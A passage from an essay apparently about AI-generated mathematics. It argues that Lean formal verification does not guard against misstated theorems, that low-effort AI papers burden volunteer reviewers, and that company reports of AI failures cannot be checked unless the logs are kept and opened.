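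This reply is largely right about novelty and credit in individual cases. It would be foolish to reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its bibliography is poor. The same reasoning justifies the effort put into formal verification, which prevents the kind of error that spreads furthest.

The reply fails for misstated theorems, because a valid proof of the wrong statement can do the same damage as a false theorem. Suppose a mathematician reads that an AI has proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, when the Lean code covers only a special case, and uses the full conjecture in a new paper. If the unformalized part of the proof is wrong, the new paper relies on an unproved claim. Lean would catch the problem if the new paper were also formalized, since its author would have to import a theorem that isn't there, but Lean doesn't check citations in an ordinary paper.

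Correcting a paper also takes up the time of people other than its author. A reader may work through a 150-page paper and find that its result dates from 1982, while the person who posted it may have spent ten minutes on a prompt. One such paper is a nuisance, but hundreds can drive away the volunteers who find the mistakes, and a community recovers slowly after losing its best readers.

A correction also requires somebody to discover the mistake. People tend to notice a false theorem eventually, because somebody uses it and derives a contradiction. But when a company understates its failures or omits the help its staff gave, no later proof fails, so the claim can stand indefinitely while people use it to decide which system to buy or which research to fund, or to judge how fast AI is advancing. In 2050 a historian should be able to recheck the Lean files from October 2026 with an old copy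 of the kernel, but will be able to check the failure count only if OpenAI has kept its logs and agrees to open them.
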